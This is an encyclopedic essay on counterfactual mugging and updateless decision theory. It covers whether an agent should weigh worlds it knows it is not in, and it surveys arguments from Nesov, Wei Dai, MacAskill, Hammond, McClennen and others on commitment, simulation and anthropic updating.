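# Whether to care about worlds one has learned one is not in

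## The question and the kinds of uncertainty it involves

Decision theory is the study of how a rational agent should choose when it does not know what will happen. In the ordinary theory, an agent waiting for a coin to land gives some weight to heads and some to tails, then stops planning for heads once it sees tails. Since the late 2000s, a small literature has developed on whether the agent should still give heads some weight, even though it knows that heads did not come up. The question belongs partly to ethics, since it concerns what a person ought to care about. It also belongs to the philosophy of physics, because on one serious interpretation of quantum mechanics both outcomes of a suitable coin toss really happen.

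### Counterfactual mugging

Much of this literature starts from a puzzle in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a post on the site LessWrong. (A commenter on the post noted that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar idea of Joshua Von Korff's in 2007.) Omega, a being that reliably predicts people's choices and never lies, tells a person that it has tossed a fair coin. The coin fell tails, so Omega asks the person for $100. Had it fallen heads, Omega would have paid them $10,000, but only if it predicted that they would hand over the $100 on tails. Nothing else depends on the choice. The person will never meet Omega again, and they learned of the arrangement only after the toss, too late to make a promise or sign a contract.

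Before the toss, a plan to pay looks very good:

- Pay on tails: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
- Refuse on tails: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Once the agent has lost the toss, the same plan looks like a waste of money. The $10,000 will never come, so paying loses $100 and refusing loses nothing. Nesov asked whether giving up the money for a merely counterfactual benefit could be an example of "winning".

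The restrictions on the case matter, as a more everyday version shows. One early commenter imagined a friend who buys you one of the last two tickets in a $10,000 draw, picks the losing one, and asks for his $100 back. Several people thought you would owe him the money, but another commenter pointed out that you will go on dealing with the friend, so the $100 buys something in the actual world. Paying Omega gets you nothing in the actual world, so any reason to pay has to come from what would have happened if the coin had landed heads.

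According to LessWrong's reference entry on the puzzle, people generally agree that anyone who can commit before the toss should do so, and they disagree only about the person who never had the chance. The two best-known decision theories are causal decision theory, which rates an act by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory, which rates an act by what it is evidence for. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* describes agents who follow either theory as refusing Omega when the request comes, though they would have seen the value of agreeing if consulted beforehand.

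### Worlds, priors and policies

A possible world is a complete way things could be, or could be for all someone knows. Two matter in the mugging, one where the coin lands heads and one where it lands tails. An agent's prior is the set of weights it gives to possible worlds before seeing some piece of evidence, here one half each. The agent calculates a plan's expected value by multiplying how well the plan does in each world by that world's weight and adding the results. The $4,950 above is an expected value.

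Updating means dropping the worlds that the evidence rules out and rescaling the weights of the rest so that they again add up to 1. Someone who rolls a die gives each face a weight of one sixth. If they learn that the number is even, they drop the three odd worlds and raise the weight of each remaining world to one third. In the mugging, learning that the coin landed tails lowers the weight of the heads world from one half to zero and raises the weight of the tails world from one half to one. The $10,000 then adds nothing to the sum because it is multiplied by zero.

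The prior in this puzzle is a point of view that the person can reconstruct, whether or not they ever held it. Using a prior may seem odd, since the person hears of the coin and its result together and so never considers heads and tails equally likely. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) raises this point by asking where the two probabilities of one half in Nesov's sum come from. They come from the fairness of the coin, and so from a time before the toss when this person was not yet thinking about it.

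A policy is a rule that gives an action for each thing the agent might observe. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) uses the term this way and distinguishes theories that choose a whole policy from theories that choose one action at a time. In the mugging, the agent has a decision to make only if Omega asks for money, so there are just two policies to compare, paying and refusing. An updateless agent picks the policy that is best according to its prior and follows it whatever it learns.

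The two methods usually agree. They do so when what happens in each world depends only on the action the agent takes in response to what it observes there. The expected value of a policy then splits into separate sums, one for each possible observation, and the agent can maximise each sum separately. Worlds with a different observation don't affect the choice, because the agent's action here makes no difference to them. Updating also rescales the weights of the remaining worlds, but this multiplies every option's total by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. The agent therefore takes the same action under the best policy as it would by updating.

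Omega breaks the condition because the payoff in the heads world depends on what the agent would do on tails. The sums no longer separate, so the ranking by prior weights can differ from the ranking by updated ones. Wei Dai built a theory around this observation in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). Dai describes it as a design for an AI's decision procedure, which weighs the results of each possible output across all the worlds it cares about. The procedure can ignore a world where its present output makes no difference, so it never needs to set that world's probability to zero and rescale the rest. Dai also showed that such an agent can get the usual answers in the usual cases. For example, if it has to predict the colour of each ball drawn from an urn that starts with five red and five white, and is scored on the accuracy of its probabilities, its probability for red should be the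 share of red balls still in the urn, just as it would be with updating.

### Caring about a world and believing one might be in it

The person facing Omega knows that the coin fell tails, so an argument for paying that relies on a remaining chance of heads is about a different case. If the heads world still has weight in the decision after the person learns the result, that weight must represent something other than belief.

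It is easy to miss this, because expected value multiplies probability by value, and a zero in either place wipes out the product. An agent that drops the heads world from its calculation may be certain that it is not in that world, or it may be indifferent to what happens there, and its behaviour will look the same. In another post, *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai lists four things that weights on possible worlds could be:

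1. Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one it is.
2. All worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one the agent is in.
3. Worlds differ in how real they are, and the weights measure this.
4. All worlds are real, and the weights express how much the agent cares about each.

Dai leaned towards the last, mainly because any choice of starting weights seems arbitrary and people tolerate arbitrariness in values better than in beliefs. Such weights form a caring measure. Evidence bears on them differently than on beliefs. Learning that the coin fell tails should make anyone certain that they are in the tails world, but it does not by itself make the heads world matter less to them, and the question is whether it should.

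Suppose that after seeing tails a person keeps a caring weight *c* on the heads world and puts 1 − *c* on the tails world, and that a dollar is worth the same in either. With Nesov's stakes, paying is better when *c* × 10,000 is more than (1 − *c*) × 100, or when *c* is above roughly 0.0099. Full updating sets *c* at zero and updatelessness leaves it at one half, but a person who keeps even one per cent of their concern on heads should pay. The standard case therefore separates people who keep some concern from people who keep none, without showing much about how much they keep.

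Someone might also pay without caring about the world where the coin fell heads. To make its prediction, Omega might simulate the person being asked for $100, and the person now hearing the request might be that simulation. In that case the real coin may have fallen heads, and agreeing to pay would earn the real person money. *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* (2023), where UDT stands for updateless decision theory, treats this as a separate motive. It also notes that the suggestion contradicts the setup, because Omega is honest and has said that the coin fell tails. Someone who pays for this reason is unsure which situation they are in and is doing what seems best given that doubt, as ordinary decision theory recommends, so their case is easier than that of someone who is sure they are in the tails world.

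### Four sources of uncertainty

The coin example has not yet specified where the uncertainty comes from. This matters because some people would care about the heads world only if it exists, and whether it exists depends on the source of the uncertainty.

The many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics goes back to the physicist Hugh Everett in 1957. Its central idea, according to Lev Vaidman's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, revised June 2026), is that whenever a quantum experiment has several possible outcomes, all of them occur, each in its own branch. Vaidman calls the branches worlds and keeps the word "Universe" for the whole that contains them. The quantum state assigns each branch a number called an amplitude, and the squared size of that number is the branch's measure of existence. The measures of all the branches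 add up to 1. Nobody can feel the measure of their own branch. If standard quantum theory gives outcome A a probability of 1/3 and outcome B a probability of 2/3, a believer in many worlds expects both to happen, with measures of 1/3 and 2/3. Vaidman proposes that such a believer cares about all their successor worlds in proportion to their measures, and so acts much as other people do when they weigh probabilities. This proposal covers branches in the person's future, and how much to care about a branch that split off a minute ago is a separate question.

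In other accounts of quantum mechanics, only one outcome occurs, and the other never happens anywhere. If the outcome is random, its probability is still an objective chance, fixed by the physical world rather than by anyone's lack of knowledge. *Classical Many-Worlds Interpretation* (2024) describes a case without chance, a coin toss in a deterministic classical world. The initial conditions already fix the result, and "fifty per cent" only expresses our ignorance of the details. This kind of uncertainty, in which we don't know a settled fact about the world, is empirical ignorance.

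A person can also be uncertain about logical facts. Whether the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is a one followed by a hundred zeros) follows from the definition of pi, so nobody could find themselves in a world where the answer was different. Yet a person who has not done the calculation can reasonably give the digit a 50% chance of being odd. The Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* points out that standard probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes an agent with perfect knowledge of logic. Nesov's puzzle has a variant in which a digit of pi replaces the coin.

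| Source of uncertainty | Example | The outcome that did not come up |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, every outcome occurs | A photon meets a half-silvered mirror, if many-worlds is true | Exists in another branch |
| Chance, one outcome occurs | The same photon, if only one result happens and it happens at random | Could have happened, but exists nowhere |
| Empirical ignorance | A coin that fell yesterday and still lies under a cup, in a deterministic world without branches | Consistent with logic, but was never going to happen |
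| Logical ignorance | Whether the googolth digit of pi is odd | Contradicts mathematics |

People seem to tell chance and ignorance apart in ordinary life. Fox and Ülkümen (2011) review evidence that decision makers draw the distinction, and use the example of the American raid on Osama bin Laden's compound. The planners did not know whether bin Laden was inside, although that was already a settled fact, while the success of the operation was closer to a matter of chance. But many everyday probabilities mix the two in unknown proportions. David Matolcsi makes this point in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) with a forecast of a ten per cent chance of rain. Quantum randomness may affect tomorrow's weather, but someone who gives that figure has no idea how large the effect is and is not talking about it.

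It is hard to say which kind of uncertainty even an ordinary coin toss involves. Albrecht and Phillips, in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse* (2012), argue that a hand-tossed coin is a quantum event. The timing of the nerve signals that trigger the toss varies by about a millisecond, and they trace this variation to the jostling of water molecules, which they take to be quantum in origin. For a small coin and a hand speed of five metres per second, the uncertainty in the timing of toss and catch amounts to about half a turn of the coin, which is enough to change which face lands up. They present the estimate as a plausibility argument and admit that the model leaves a lot out. If they are right and many-worlds is true, the other result of an ordinary coin toss occurs in another branch.

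In a postscript to *Counterfactual Mugging*, Nesov stipulates that the coin is deterministic, in the sense that it lands the same way in the overwhelming majority of branches by measure, and asks readers to ignore the rest. The uncertainty in the standard puzzle is therefore empirical ignorance. No heads world of any significant size exists in which someone receives $10,000, so a person who would pay only to benefit a real counterpart in another branch has no reason to pay in Nesov's version.

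### Knowing the world without knowing one's place in it

Whether uncertainty comes from chance or ignorance does not determine whether the alternative worlds exist. As the table shows, when only one outcome of a chance event occurs, the world with the other outcome does not exist. A person can also be ignorant of a settled fact while both alternatives exist.

Vaidman's sleeping-pill experiment is a clear example. An experimenter takes a pill and falls asleep, and a quantum measurement then determines whether assistants carry them to room A or room B. On the many-worlds view, both happen, and an experimenter wakes in each room, in separate branches. Each wonders, with their eyes still shut, which room they are in. They are ignorant of a definite fact, which they will learn by opening their eyes. Before the measurement there was no such fact to be ignorant of, because someone who knew the whole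 quantum state would have known that both outcomes were coming.

Philosophers call this indexical or self-locating uncertainty, which is uncertainty about where one is in reality rather than what reality is like. It does not depend on quantum mechanics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) gives John Perry's example of an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library. He could read a full account of the building and a biography of himself and still not know that he is the man described or which floor he is on. The entry also retells David Lewis's story of two gods who know every fact about their world except which god each of them is. It compares being in this position to having a complete map without knowing where to put the "you are here" arrow. The same uncertainty arises in cosmology. Albrecht and Phillips explain that some theories of the early universe contain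 many copies of the same observer in separate "pocket universes", with identical data so far but different surroundings still to discover.

When someone learns how an ordinary coin fell, they remove a region from their map of what exists, because the place it described was never there. When the experimenter opens their eyes and sees room A, the map stays the same and they learn only where they are on it. Both people learn that they are not in a certain world, and both update their probabilities with the same arithmetic. It is much less obvious whether their concern for that world should follow its probability in both cases.

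### The main answers

Some hold that only the actual world counts, so a person who has seen the coin land tails has no reason to act for the sake of the heads world. On the updateless view, every world keeps its prior weight, and the person should pay Omega even though they know they will get nothing for it. Others count other worlds only if they exist, which includes quantum branches but excludes the world where a settled coin landed the other way. People who also care about worlds that do not exist disagree about whether to include impossible worlds, which look consistent only to someone who has not done the calculation. Another view places all value in the actual world but holds that what might have happened there changes the value of what did. A person could also pay purely because of an earlier commitment, but *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* observes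 that this gives no reason to someone who meets Omega before making one. Finally, some would set aside only part of what they have learned, so that the worlds they have ruled out keep a reduced weight or keep their weight only for certain decisions.

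## The view that only the world one is in counts

On the simplest view of the mugging, people should care about a world only to the extent that they believe they are in it. Someone who has seen the coin land tails knows they are not in the heads world, so they should give that world no weight and keep their $100.

People who hold this view can agree with the other side that, if the coin had landed heads, a person who refuses to pay on tails would have missed out on $10,000. They deny only that this is a reason to hand over money now. Chris Leong, writing on LessWrong, asked why anyone should care about something that isn't real. Leong added that even if other worlds are real in some sense, nothing seems to rule out an agent with no interest in them. We can easily imagine agents with far stranger tastes, such as one that enjoys being hit on the skull with a hammer, so we should be able to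 imagine one that cares only about its own world. David Lewis, who believed that every possible world exists, still thought people could reasonably be indifferent to the others. Anyone who thinks such an agent ought to pay has to find a mistake in its reasoning.

### Choosing among the outcomes still open

Economists have a general argument for considering only what lies ahead, and Peter Hammond gave it its best-known form in 1988. Hammond works with decision trees, diagrams that fork wherever the agent has to choose, wherever a lottery with known odds takes place, and wherever some uncertain fact comes to light. Each path through the tree ends in a consequence. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, published a plain-language summary of the argument, written by an AI model and endorsed by Hammond. Its main assumptions are these:

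- Only consequences matter. If two trees put the same consequences within reach, acceptable behaviour leads to the same consequences in both, however differently the trees fork.
- What an agent does at a choice point does not depend on how it got there. If we cut off the part of the tree that still lies ahead and treat it as a separate problem, the same choices remain acceptable.
- The agent has a rule that covers every finite tree anyone could draw.

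Hammond proved that an agent who meets these conditions behaves as if it ranked all its prospects without gaps or cycles. If small changes in the odds never abruptly change which choices are acceptable, it also behaves as if it maximised expected utility, the probability-weighted average of how much it wants each possible outcome. With some further assumptions, the agent has its own probabilities and updates them by Bayes' rule.

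Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, reformulates the argument in terms of regret, starting with an example from the statistician L. J. Savage. A car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio, and a buyer is inclined to add the radio because the extra seems small next to the total. Then he realises that he would not pay $93.85 for a radio if he already owned the car. Buying the radio would be a mistake he could foresee regretting. Hammond distinguishes this from the regret of someone who takes a good gamble and loses, which is due only to bad luck. He shows that avoiding every foreseeable mistake, in every decision tree, again requires most of the standard theory.

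After the coin lands tails, the only choice left in the decision tree is between losing $100 and losing nothing. An agent who treats that choice as a separate problem refuses to pay.

In an ordinary decision tree, an agent can safely reason this way because choosing by what lies ahead never conflicts with the best plan it could have made at the start. Hammond's *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games* states the assumption behind this, which is that there is no reason to expect nature's "choice" to change when someone changes the options in a one-person tree. The assumption fails in games, because the other players may respond to a change in one player's options. To fix this, Hammond adds an exact copy of the player, an idea he credits to Pierpaolo Battigalli. The copy bets on what the other players will do but cannot affect their outcomes.

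Omega breaks the assumption, because its payment on heads depends on what the agent would do on tails. We could restore the tree by putting Omega's prediction at the start, as an event that nobody influences. But then paying on tails costs $100 whatever Omega has predicted, and the tree no longer shows why anyone would want to be a person who pays. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026) argues that decision theory shades into game theory whenever predictions concern what someone would do in other circumstances. Hammond's theorem therefore supports ignoring closed branches where this leaves the agent no worse off by any standard, and the mugging is not such a case.

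The argument also leaves open what counts as a consequence. *Consequentialism in dynamic games* (Perea 2025) gives the example of a person who is leaving a heated discussion with a friend, Barbara, and has to decide whether to slam the door. They might want to slam it if they believe Barbara would have started shouting had they stayed, and to leave quietly otherwise. This person is not a consequentialist if consequences include only what people actually do, but is one if the description of each consequence also includes what Barbara would have done. An agent who cares about the heads world could satisfy Hammond's principle in the same way, by including what would have happened there in its description of each outcome. Mark Machina replied to Hammond that risks a person has already borne can matter to their later choices. Getting from consequentialism to refusing Omega requires the further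 claim that unrealised events are not worth caring about, which is what Leong's question was about.

### Guaranteed payoffs

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more direct argument in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), which is about a theory developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Someone who follows functional decision theory asks what would happen if their decision procedure gave one answer or another everywhere it runs, including inside a predictor's model of them. MacAskill objects that the theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, according to which a person who is certain about the state of the world and what each option would bring should choose the option that brings the most, with no need to calculate expected values. Under this principle, the person in the mugging should not pay, because they know that the coin fell tails and that paying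 is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

MacAskill's own example has higher stakes. The last person left in the universe must take one of two open boxes. Left holds a live bomb, and anyone who takes that box will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated the person and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted that they would take Right. She makes a mistake once in a trillion trillion cases. In a note, she wrote that she had predicted Right and so had put the bomb in Left.

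Someone who follows functional decision theory takes Left and burns. The reasoning is easiest to follow if one imagines choosing a rule in advance. Always taking Right costs $100 every time. Always taking Left loses nothing unless the predictor makes a mistake, which has a probability of 10⁻²⁴, so it is the better rule as long as burning to death is less bad than losing 10²⁶ dollars. But the person in front of the boxes can see the bomb, and MacAskill thinks it is obvious that they should pay the $100.

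A commenter pointed out that MacAskill's description of the case does not specify what the simulated person saw. If the simulated person saw an empty Left box, they would have taken Left, so a person who now sees a bomb there can conclude that the predictor made a mistake, and even an updateless agent would take Right. Elias Schmied (2026), in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, fixes this by stipulating that the prediction is about what the person does if they see a bomb in Left. Many readers still find it absurd to take Left. Schmied reports that Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed the paper on functional decision theory, called the recommendation "insane". *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026) repeats the complaint that the theory's recommendations are implausible on their face.

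Relying too heavily on that reaction alone would be unwise, because the case combines a horrible death with a probability too small for anyone to grasp intuitively. Schmied also notes that a real person in this position should wonder whether they had gone mad. The mugging has modest stakes and even odds, and people's intuitions about it vary much more.

One might object that nobody is completely certain of anything. MacAskill replies that similar principles could cover near-certainty. The mugging case supports this reply, because if a person who has seen tails still gives heads one chance in a million, the possible $10,000 adds one cent to the expected value of paying.

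MacAskill also doesn't find it compelling to assess people by how well they do in possible worlds they are not in, which is the standard that makes paying look good. He gives the example of someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, then tasted both and preferred hummus. He argues that the avocado sandwich is the better choice by their prior, yet they should obviously take the hummus. Abram Demski, who researches updateless theories, replied in the comments that this misapplies the standard, because the best policy by the prior is to take whichever sandwich one turns out to like. Demski is right about the sandwiches, so the example does not count against judging policies by the prior. It also doesn't settle the dispute about the bomb and the mugging, where the best policy and the best act differ.

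Demski added that nobody should state a decision problem without a well-specified way of putting agents into it. In the bomb problem, any such procedure would put nearly everyone who takes Left in front of an empty box. Demski would judge agents by how they do across the whole procedure, while MacAskill asks about the one person who is already facing the box with the bomb in it.

Oesterheld (2017) makes a related argument in *Decision Theory and the Irrelevance of Impossible Outcomes*, starting from the long disagreement over Newcomb's problem, in which each side finds its own answer obvious. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would also take an open box containing $1,000. If the predictor never errs, nobody can take both boxes and find the million. Someone who ignores impossible outcomes therefore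 compares only $1,000,000 for taking one box with $1,000 for taking both. In the mugging, nobody can receive the $10,000 once the coin has landed tails, so ignoring impossible outcomes favours refusing Omega, even for a person who takes one box in Newcomb's problem.

A LessWrong commenter on *Decision theory and the irrelevance of impossible outcomes* observed that what is impossible depends on what one knows. The $10,000 becomes impossible only when the agent learns how the coin fell, so the principle should concern outcomes that are impossible at the time of the decision. An updateless agent can agree that impossible outcomes are irrelevant and still pay, because it judges what is possible by what it knew before the toss.

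### The plan made before the toss

The main difficulty for this view is that the same person, if asked before the toss, would commit to paying. Their values are the same before and after the toss, and they had already taken the possibility of tails into account.

The person facing Omega would have agreed beforehand that they should pay if the coin fell tails. Now that it has, they think they should not. They have changed their mind about what to do on tails, although all they have learned is that tails came up. This differs from an ordinary change of plan, such as setting out for a shop and going home on hearing that it is closed, because the shopper would have agreed before leaving that they should go home if the shop turned out to be closed.

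This can be costly even when the prizes are ordinary. Suppose a reliable predictor offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you get $2 if you win and owe $1 if you lose. Nobody enforces the bet, and the predictor pays when you win only if it predicted that you would have paid if you had lost. For someone who would pay, the bet is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1, or 50 cents. Someone who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would keep their dollar after losing, so the predictor would never pay them when they won.

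Hammond studied a similar conflict in a 1976 paper on changing tastes, whose abstract appears in *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, a list of his work. He distinguished naive agents, whose choices are likely to depart from their plans, from sophisticated ones. In the mugging, a naive agent plans to pay and then refuses, while a sophisticated agent foresees the refusal. Neither gets the $4,950 in expected value unless something makes them follow the plan. Hammond's later test of predictable regret doesn't settle whether to pay, because its result depends on when one applies it. Paying on tails is a loss on a good gamble if we judge from before the toss, but a waste of $100 if we judge from after it.

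MacAskill answers by assessing acts and people separately. A chess player wins by checkmating the opponent, but plays better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. Similarly, causal decision theory can be applied to acts, characters and rules, and it may favour a character that leads to acts it does not favour. MacAskill would say that such an act is irrational but comes from a disposition it was rational to have. On this account, a person who expects to meet predictors like Omega should become someone who pays, though paying is still a mistake when the time comes.

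Schmied argues that this does not go far enough when the coin is deterministic and nobody anticipated the situation. Once the person knows that the coin fell tails, the heads world no longer counts in any assessment that uses this knowledge, including an assessment of characters and rules. If they had no chance to form a suitable disposition earlier, they have no reason to want one now.

### Paying because of a commitment

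A person can accept that only the actual world counts and still pay Omega if they committed themselves earlier, as Julian Stastny argues in *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT*. Someone who updates in the usual way notices that they will sometimes act differently from how they now wish they would. They can't foresee every case, so they make a general commitment to act as they would have wanted to commit themselves, had they known about the case at the time. If they began with a decision theory X, Stastny says they have become "Son of X". They don't need to care about unreal worlds, because when they commit, heads and tails are both still possible for all they know, and the commitment raises their expected winnings.

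Schmied calls the same step "the great commitment" and presents it as a kind of loyalty to one's past self, separate from decision theory. One example is Derek Parfit's hitchhiker, who is dying in the desert when a driver offers a lift. The driver predicts people very well and will help only someone who will pay $1,000 on reaching the city. Once in the city, the hitchhiker has already been rescued and gains nothing by paying. A person who has made the commitment pays anyway, which is why the driver was willing to rescue them. Schmied compares this to telling yourself at night to get up early, which can work in the morning even when you don't feel like it.

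Philosophers had versions of this idea long before the LessWrong literature. David Gauthier held that an act can be rational because it expresses a disposition that was rational to adopt. Edward McClennen argued for "resolute choice", in which an agent follows through on a plan even when the next step has become unattractive in itself. In *Consequentialist constructions*, McClennen (1990) examined Hammond's principle that "the structure of the decision tree must be irrelevant" to the consequences of acceptable behaviour. A resolute agent departs from part of Hammond's framework because its choices can depend on a plan it made earlier.

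McClennen's defence of resoluteness does not obviously extend to the mugging. In *Connections*, another chapter of the same book, he describes resolute choice as a solution for agents who fail to carry out their own plans because their way of evaluating risks conflicts with expected utility theory. The person facing Omega may be an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he wanted plans that an agent can defend both when planning and when choosing, on the ground that coordination over time saves resources the agent values at both times. But after tails, paying Omega saves nothing that the person values.

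There are other ways to defend following through. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, surveys arguments that it can be rational not to reconsider a decision, and that an agent may rationally act on a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to a choice they do not prefer. The usual objection is that rationality concerns what makes sense from a person's present point of view, which doesn't include what they wanted last week. Schmied's appeal to loyalty at least gives the person something actual to care about, since their past self existed and made the commitment. Wei Dai objected in the comments that Schmied gives up on the word "rational" too early, and would rather look for an account on which people should always do what is rational. Schmied doesn't consider the commitment framing final either.

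### Being born into the problem

A person has to make the commitment before learning that the coin landed tails. If Omega tells someone the result before they have committed, committing then would only cost them $100. Stastny describes such a person as "born into" the problem. The phrase also covers facts that a person has known for as long as they have been able to commit to anything. If Omega had tossed its coin in 1900 and every child learned the result at school, nobody alive today would ever have been able to commit while giving heads a weight of one half, so this argument would give none of them a reason to pay.

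The rule in Christopher Meacham's 2010 paper on binding seems to avoid the restriction. Schmied summarises it as doing what you would have bound yourself to do. Unlike an actual commitment, this rule can apply to someone who never had the chance to bind themselves. But it treats a promise that nobody made as binding, and a person who cares only about the actual world can ask why that promise should bind them, just as they asked why they should care about a hypothetical $10,000.

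It also matters whether the person commits before or after Omega makes its prediction. Suppose they commit after the prediction but before learning about the coin. Someone who began with causal decision theory will not pay, as Stastny explains, because the commitment cannot have caused a prediction already made. Someone who began with evidential decision theory can still pay, because committing is evidence that Omega predicted it. The evidence need not be strong. If committing raises the probability that Omega predicted payment by *d*, it adds 0.5 × *d* × $10,000 to the expected winnings and costs 0.5 × $100, so it is worthwhile whenever *d* is above one percentage point.

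| When the person commits | Began with causal decision theory | Began with evidential decision theory |
|---|---|---|
| Before Omega's prediction and before learning the result | Pays | Pays |
| After the prediction, before learning the result | Refuses | Pays |
| After learning that the coin fell tails | Refuses | Refuses |

Schmied thinks the middle case hardly matters for humans, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell whether they would one day make the commitment. The case in the bottom row is harder to dismiss. Commitment explains why a prudent person would pay in most muggings, but it gives the unprepared victim in the standard puzzle no reason to pay.

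### Paying because one might be the simulation

An unprepared person can still have a self-interested reason to pay if they suspect that they are a simulation Omega is using to make its prediction. Treutlein (2017), in *Anthropic uncertainty in the Evidential Blackmail*, explains that this suspicion is hard to dismiss because a simulation that could tell it was a simulation would not serve its purpose. Anyone a predictor simulates therefore cannot be sure whether they are the original. Treutlein says that this makes their reasoning "more updateless", because they do not know their exact position in the thought experiment.

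Suppose Omega runs a simulation only when the real coin lands heads, because it needs a prediction only in that case. It tells the simulated person that the coin landed tails and asks for $100. So the request reaches a simulated person on heads and a real person on tails. If someone who hears it thinks they are equally likely to be either, and wants the real person to do well, paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100. This is the original $4,950, but the weight of one half is now an ordinary belief about whether they are in the simulation. Even a follower of causal decision theory should pay, because if they are simulated, agreeing to pay causes Omega to give the real person $10,000.

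The argument depends heavily on how Omega makes its predictions. MacAskill points out that most ways of predicting people don't involve anything like simulating their thoughts. A predictor might know that the Scots tend to choose one way and the English another, or might rely on someone's past choices. Stastny adds that simulating a complex agent takes a lot of computation, so a predictor might use a rough model, which would probably not give the same answers. If the model is too rough to reproduce the thought "Am I a model?", anyone who has that thought can conclude that they are real.

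The simulated person must also want what the real person wants. Stastny imagines an agent that cares only about paperclips. Omega could learn just as much about how the agent reasons by simulating a version that cares about staplers instead, but neither version would want to help the other. The same problem arises with selfish people, because a simulated person who cares only about their own future has no reason to want someone else to receive $10,000.

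The argument also means doubting Omega's word, contrary to the setup. A reader commenting on Schmied's essay said that the possibility of being simulated was the only argument they could follow for taking the box with the bomb. Schmied thought it useful for building intuition, but replied that it does not answer the question of what to do if you really are in the situation.

### The price of updating

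The simulation argument also requires a method for assigning probabilities to one's own position, and different methods give different results. If Omega simulates the person however the coin lands, someone who hears the request could be the simulated person on heads, the simulated person on tails, or the real person on tails. The self-indication assumption, which favours worlds that contain more people in one's position, gives each possibility a probability of one third. Under the self-sampling assumption, one reasons as a random member of the group within each world, so the simulated person on heads gets one half. Paying is the better choice under both assumptions in this example, but in other cases the choice of method matters a great deal.

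Stastny considers this kind of reasoning, called anthropic reasoning, dubious, and thinks the trouble it causes is the best motive for giving up updating altogether. Anthony DiGiovanni argued the opposite in a 2024 post, *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (EDT is evidential decision theory). A commenter on Stastny's post gave a reason to side with DiGiovanni, that nobody can avoid asking how likely their existence and observations would be if a hypothesis were true. I need some answer to that question to judge how likely the hypothesis is, given that I exist and see what I see.

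On this view, an evidential decision theorist who uses the self-indication assumption can accept a series of bets that is certain to lose money, called a Dutch book. Suppose a person goes to sleep before a fair coin toss. On heads they wake up as usual, and on tails a machine makes an exact copy of them and both wake up. Each person who wakes is offered a bet that wins $1 on tails and loses $3 on heads, and each cares about the total winnings. If the coin fell tails, someone who accepts can be sure that the copy accepts too, so together they win $2.

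- Judged before the toss: 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $3 = −$0.50
- Judged on waking: 2/3 × $2 − 1/3 × $3 = +$0.33

On waking, the person counts the copy twice, first by thinking tails more likely and then by including the copy's winnings. So they accept a bet that, before the toss, they would have wanted to refuse. Suppose they had also taken a slightly favourable side bet before going to sleep, winning $2.40 on heads and losing $2.30 on tails. Across both bets, they lose 60 cents on heads and 30 cents on tails.

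A causal decision theorist who uses the self-indication assumption avoids this trap, because on waking they count only their own dollar, and the expected value, 2/3 × $1 − 1/3 × $3, is negative. Stastny notes that causal decision theory is open to a different Dutch book when combined with the self-sampling assumption. Schmied observes that evidential decision theory with updating doesn't double count in a small world without copies.

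Someone who cares only about the actual world can dismiss the mugging, since refusing Omega costs them nothing in the world they are in. They cannot dismiss the Dutch book this way, because they lose money however the coin lands.

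## The view that every world keeps its original weight

An agent that judged every bet by its original weights would avoid the sure loss in the copying example. Before the toss, the side bet is worth 5 cents on average and the bet offered on waking is worth minus 50 cents. The agent accepts the first bet and decides to refuse the second, and it still refuses after it wakes. Updateless decision theory generalizes this method. An updateless agent keeps the heads world at its original weight whatever it sees, so it pays Omega.

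Wei Dai proposed the theory in August 2009, five months after Nesov posted his puzzle. According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the name came later.

### Choosing the whole policy first

In its simplest form, the method has four steps:

1. Fix a prior P, which gives each possible world *w* a weight P(*w*). These weights never change.
2. List the policies. Each policy *π* is a table with one line for every observation the agent might make, and an action on each line.
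3. Score each policy by adding up P(*w*) × V(*w*, *π*) over all the worlds, where V(*w*, *π*) is how good world *w* turns out to be if the agent follows *π*.
4. Pick the policy with the highest score. When an observation arrives, find its line in the table and take the action on it.

The agent uses its observation only in the last step. McAllister (2011) explains in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* that the agent can do the whole calculation before it receives any input, and that it never has to work out an expected value again if it remembers the policy it chose. When the agent learns that the coin fell tails, it looks up the action that the policy assigns to tails. Learning the result cannot change that action, because the agent chose the policy while giving heads and tails equal weight.

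A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* illustrates this with an AI designer who has unlimited time and writes down the best response to every possible input before switching the machine on. The AI should return whatever the designer would have written for the input it has now. A designer who did not know how Omega's coin would fall would write "pay" next to the request for $100. A person can follow the same rule without a designer or an earlier self who made a plan, so an updateless person pays even if they have known since childhood that the coin fell tails.

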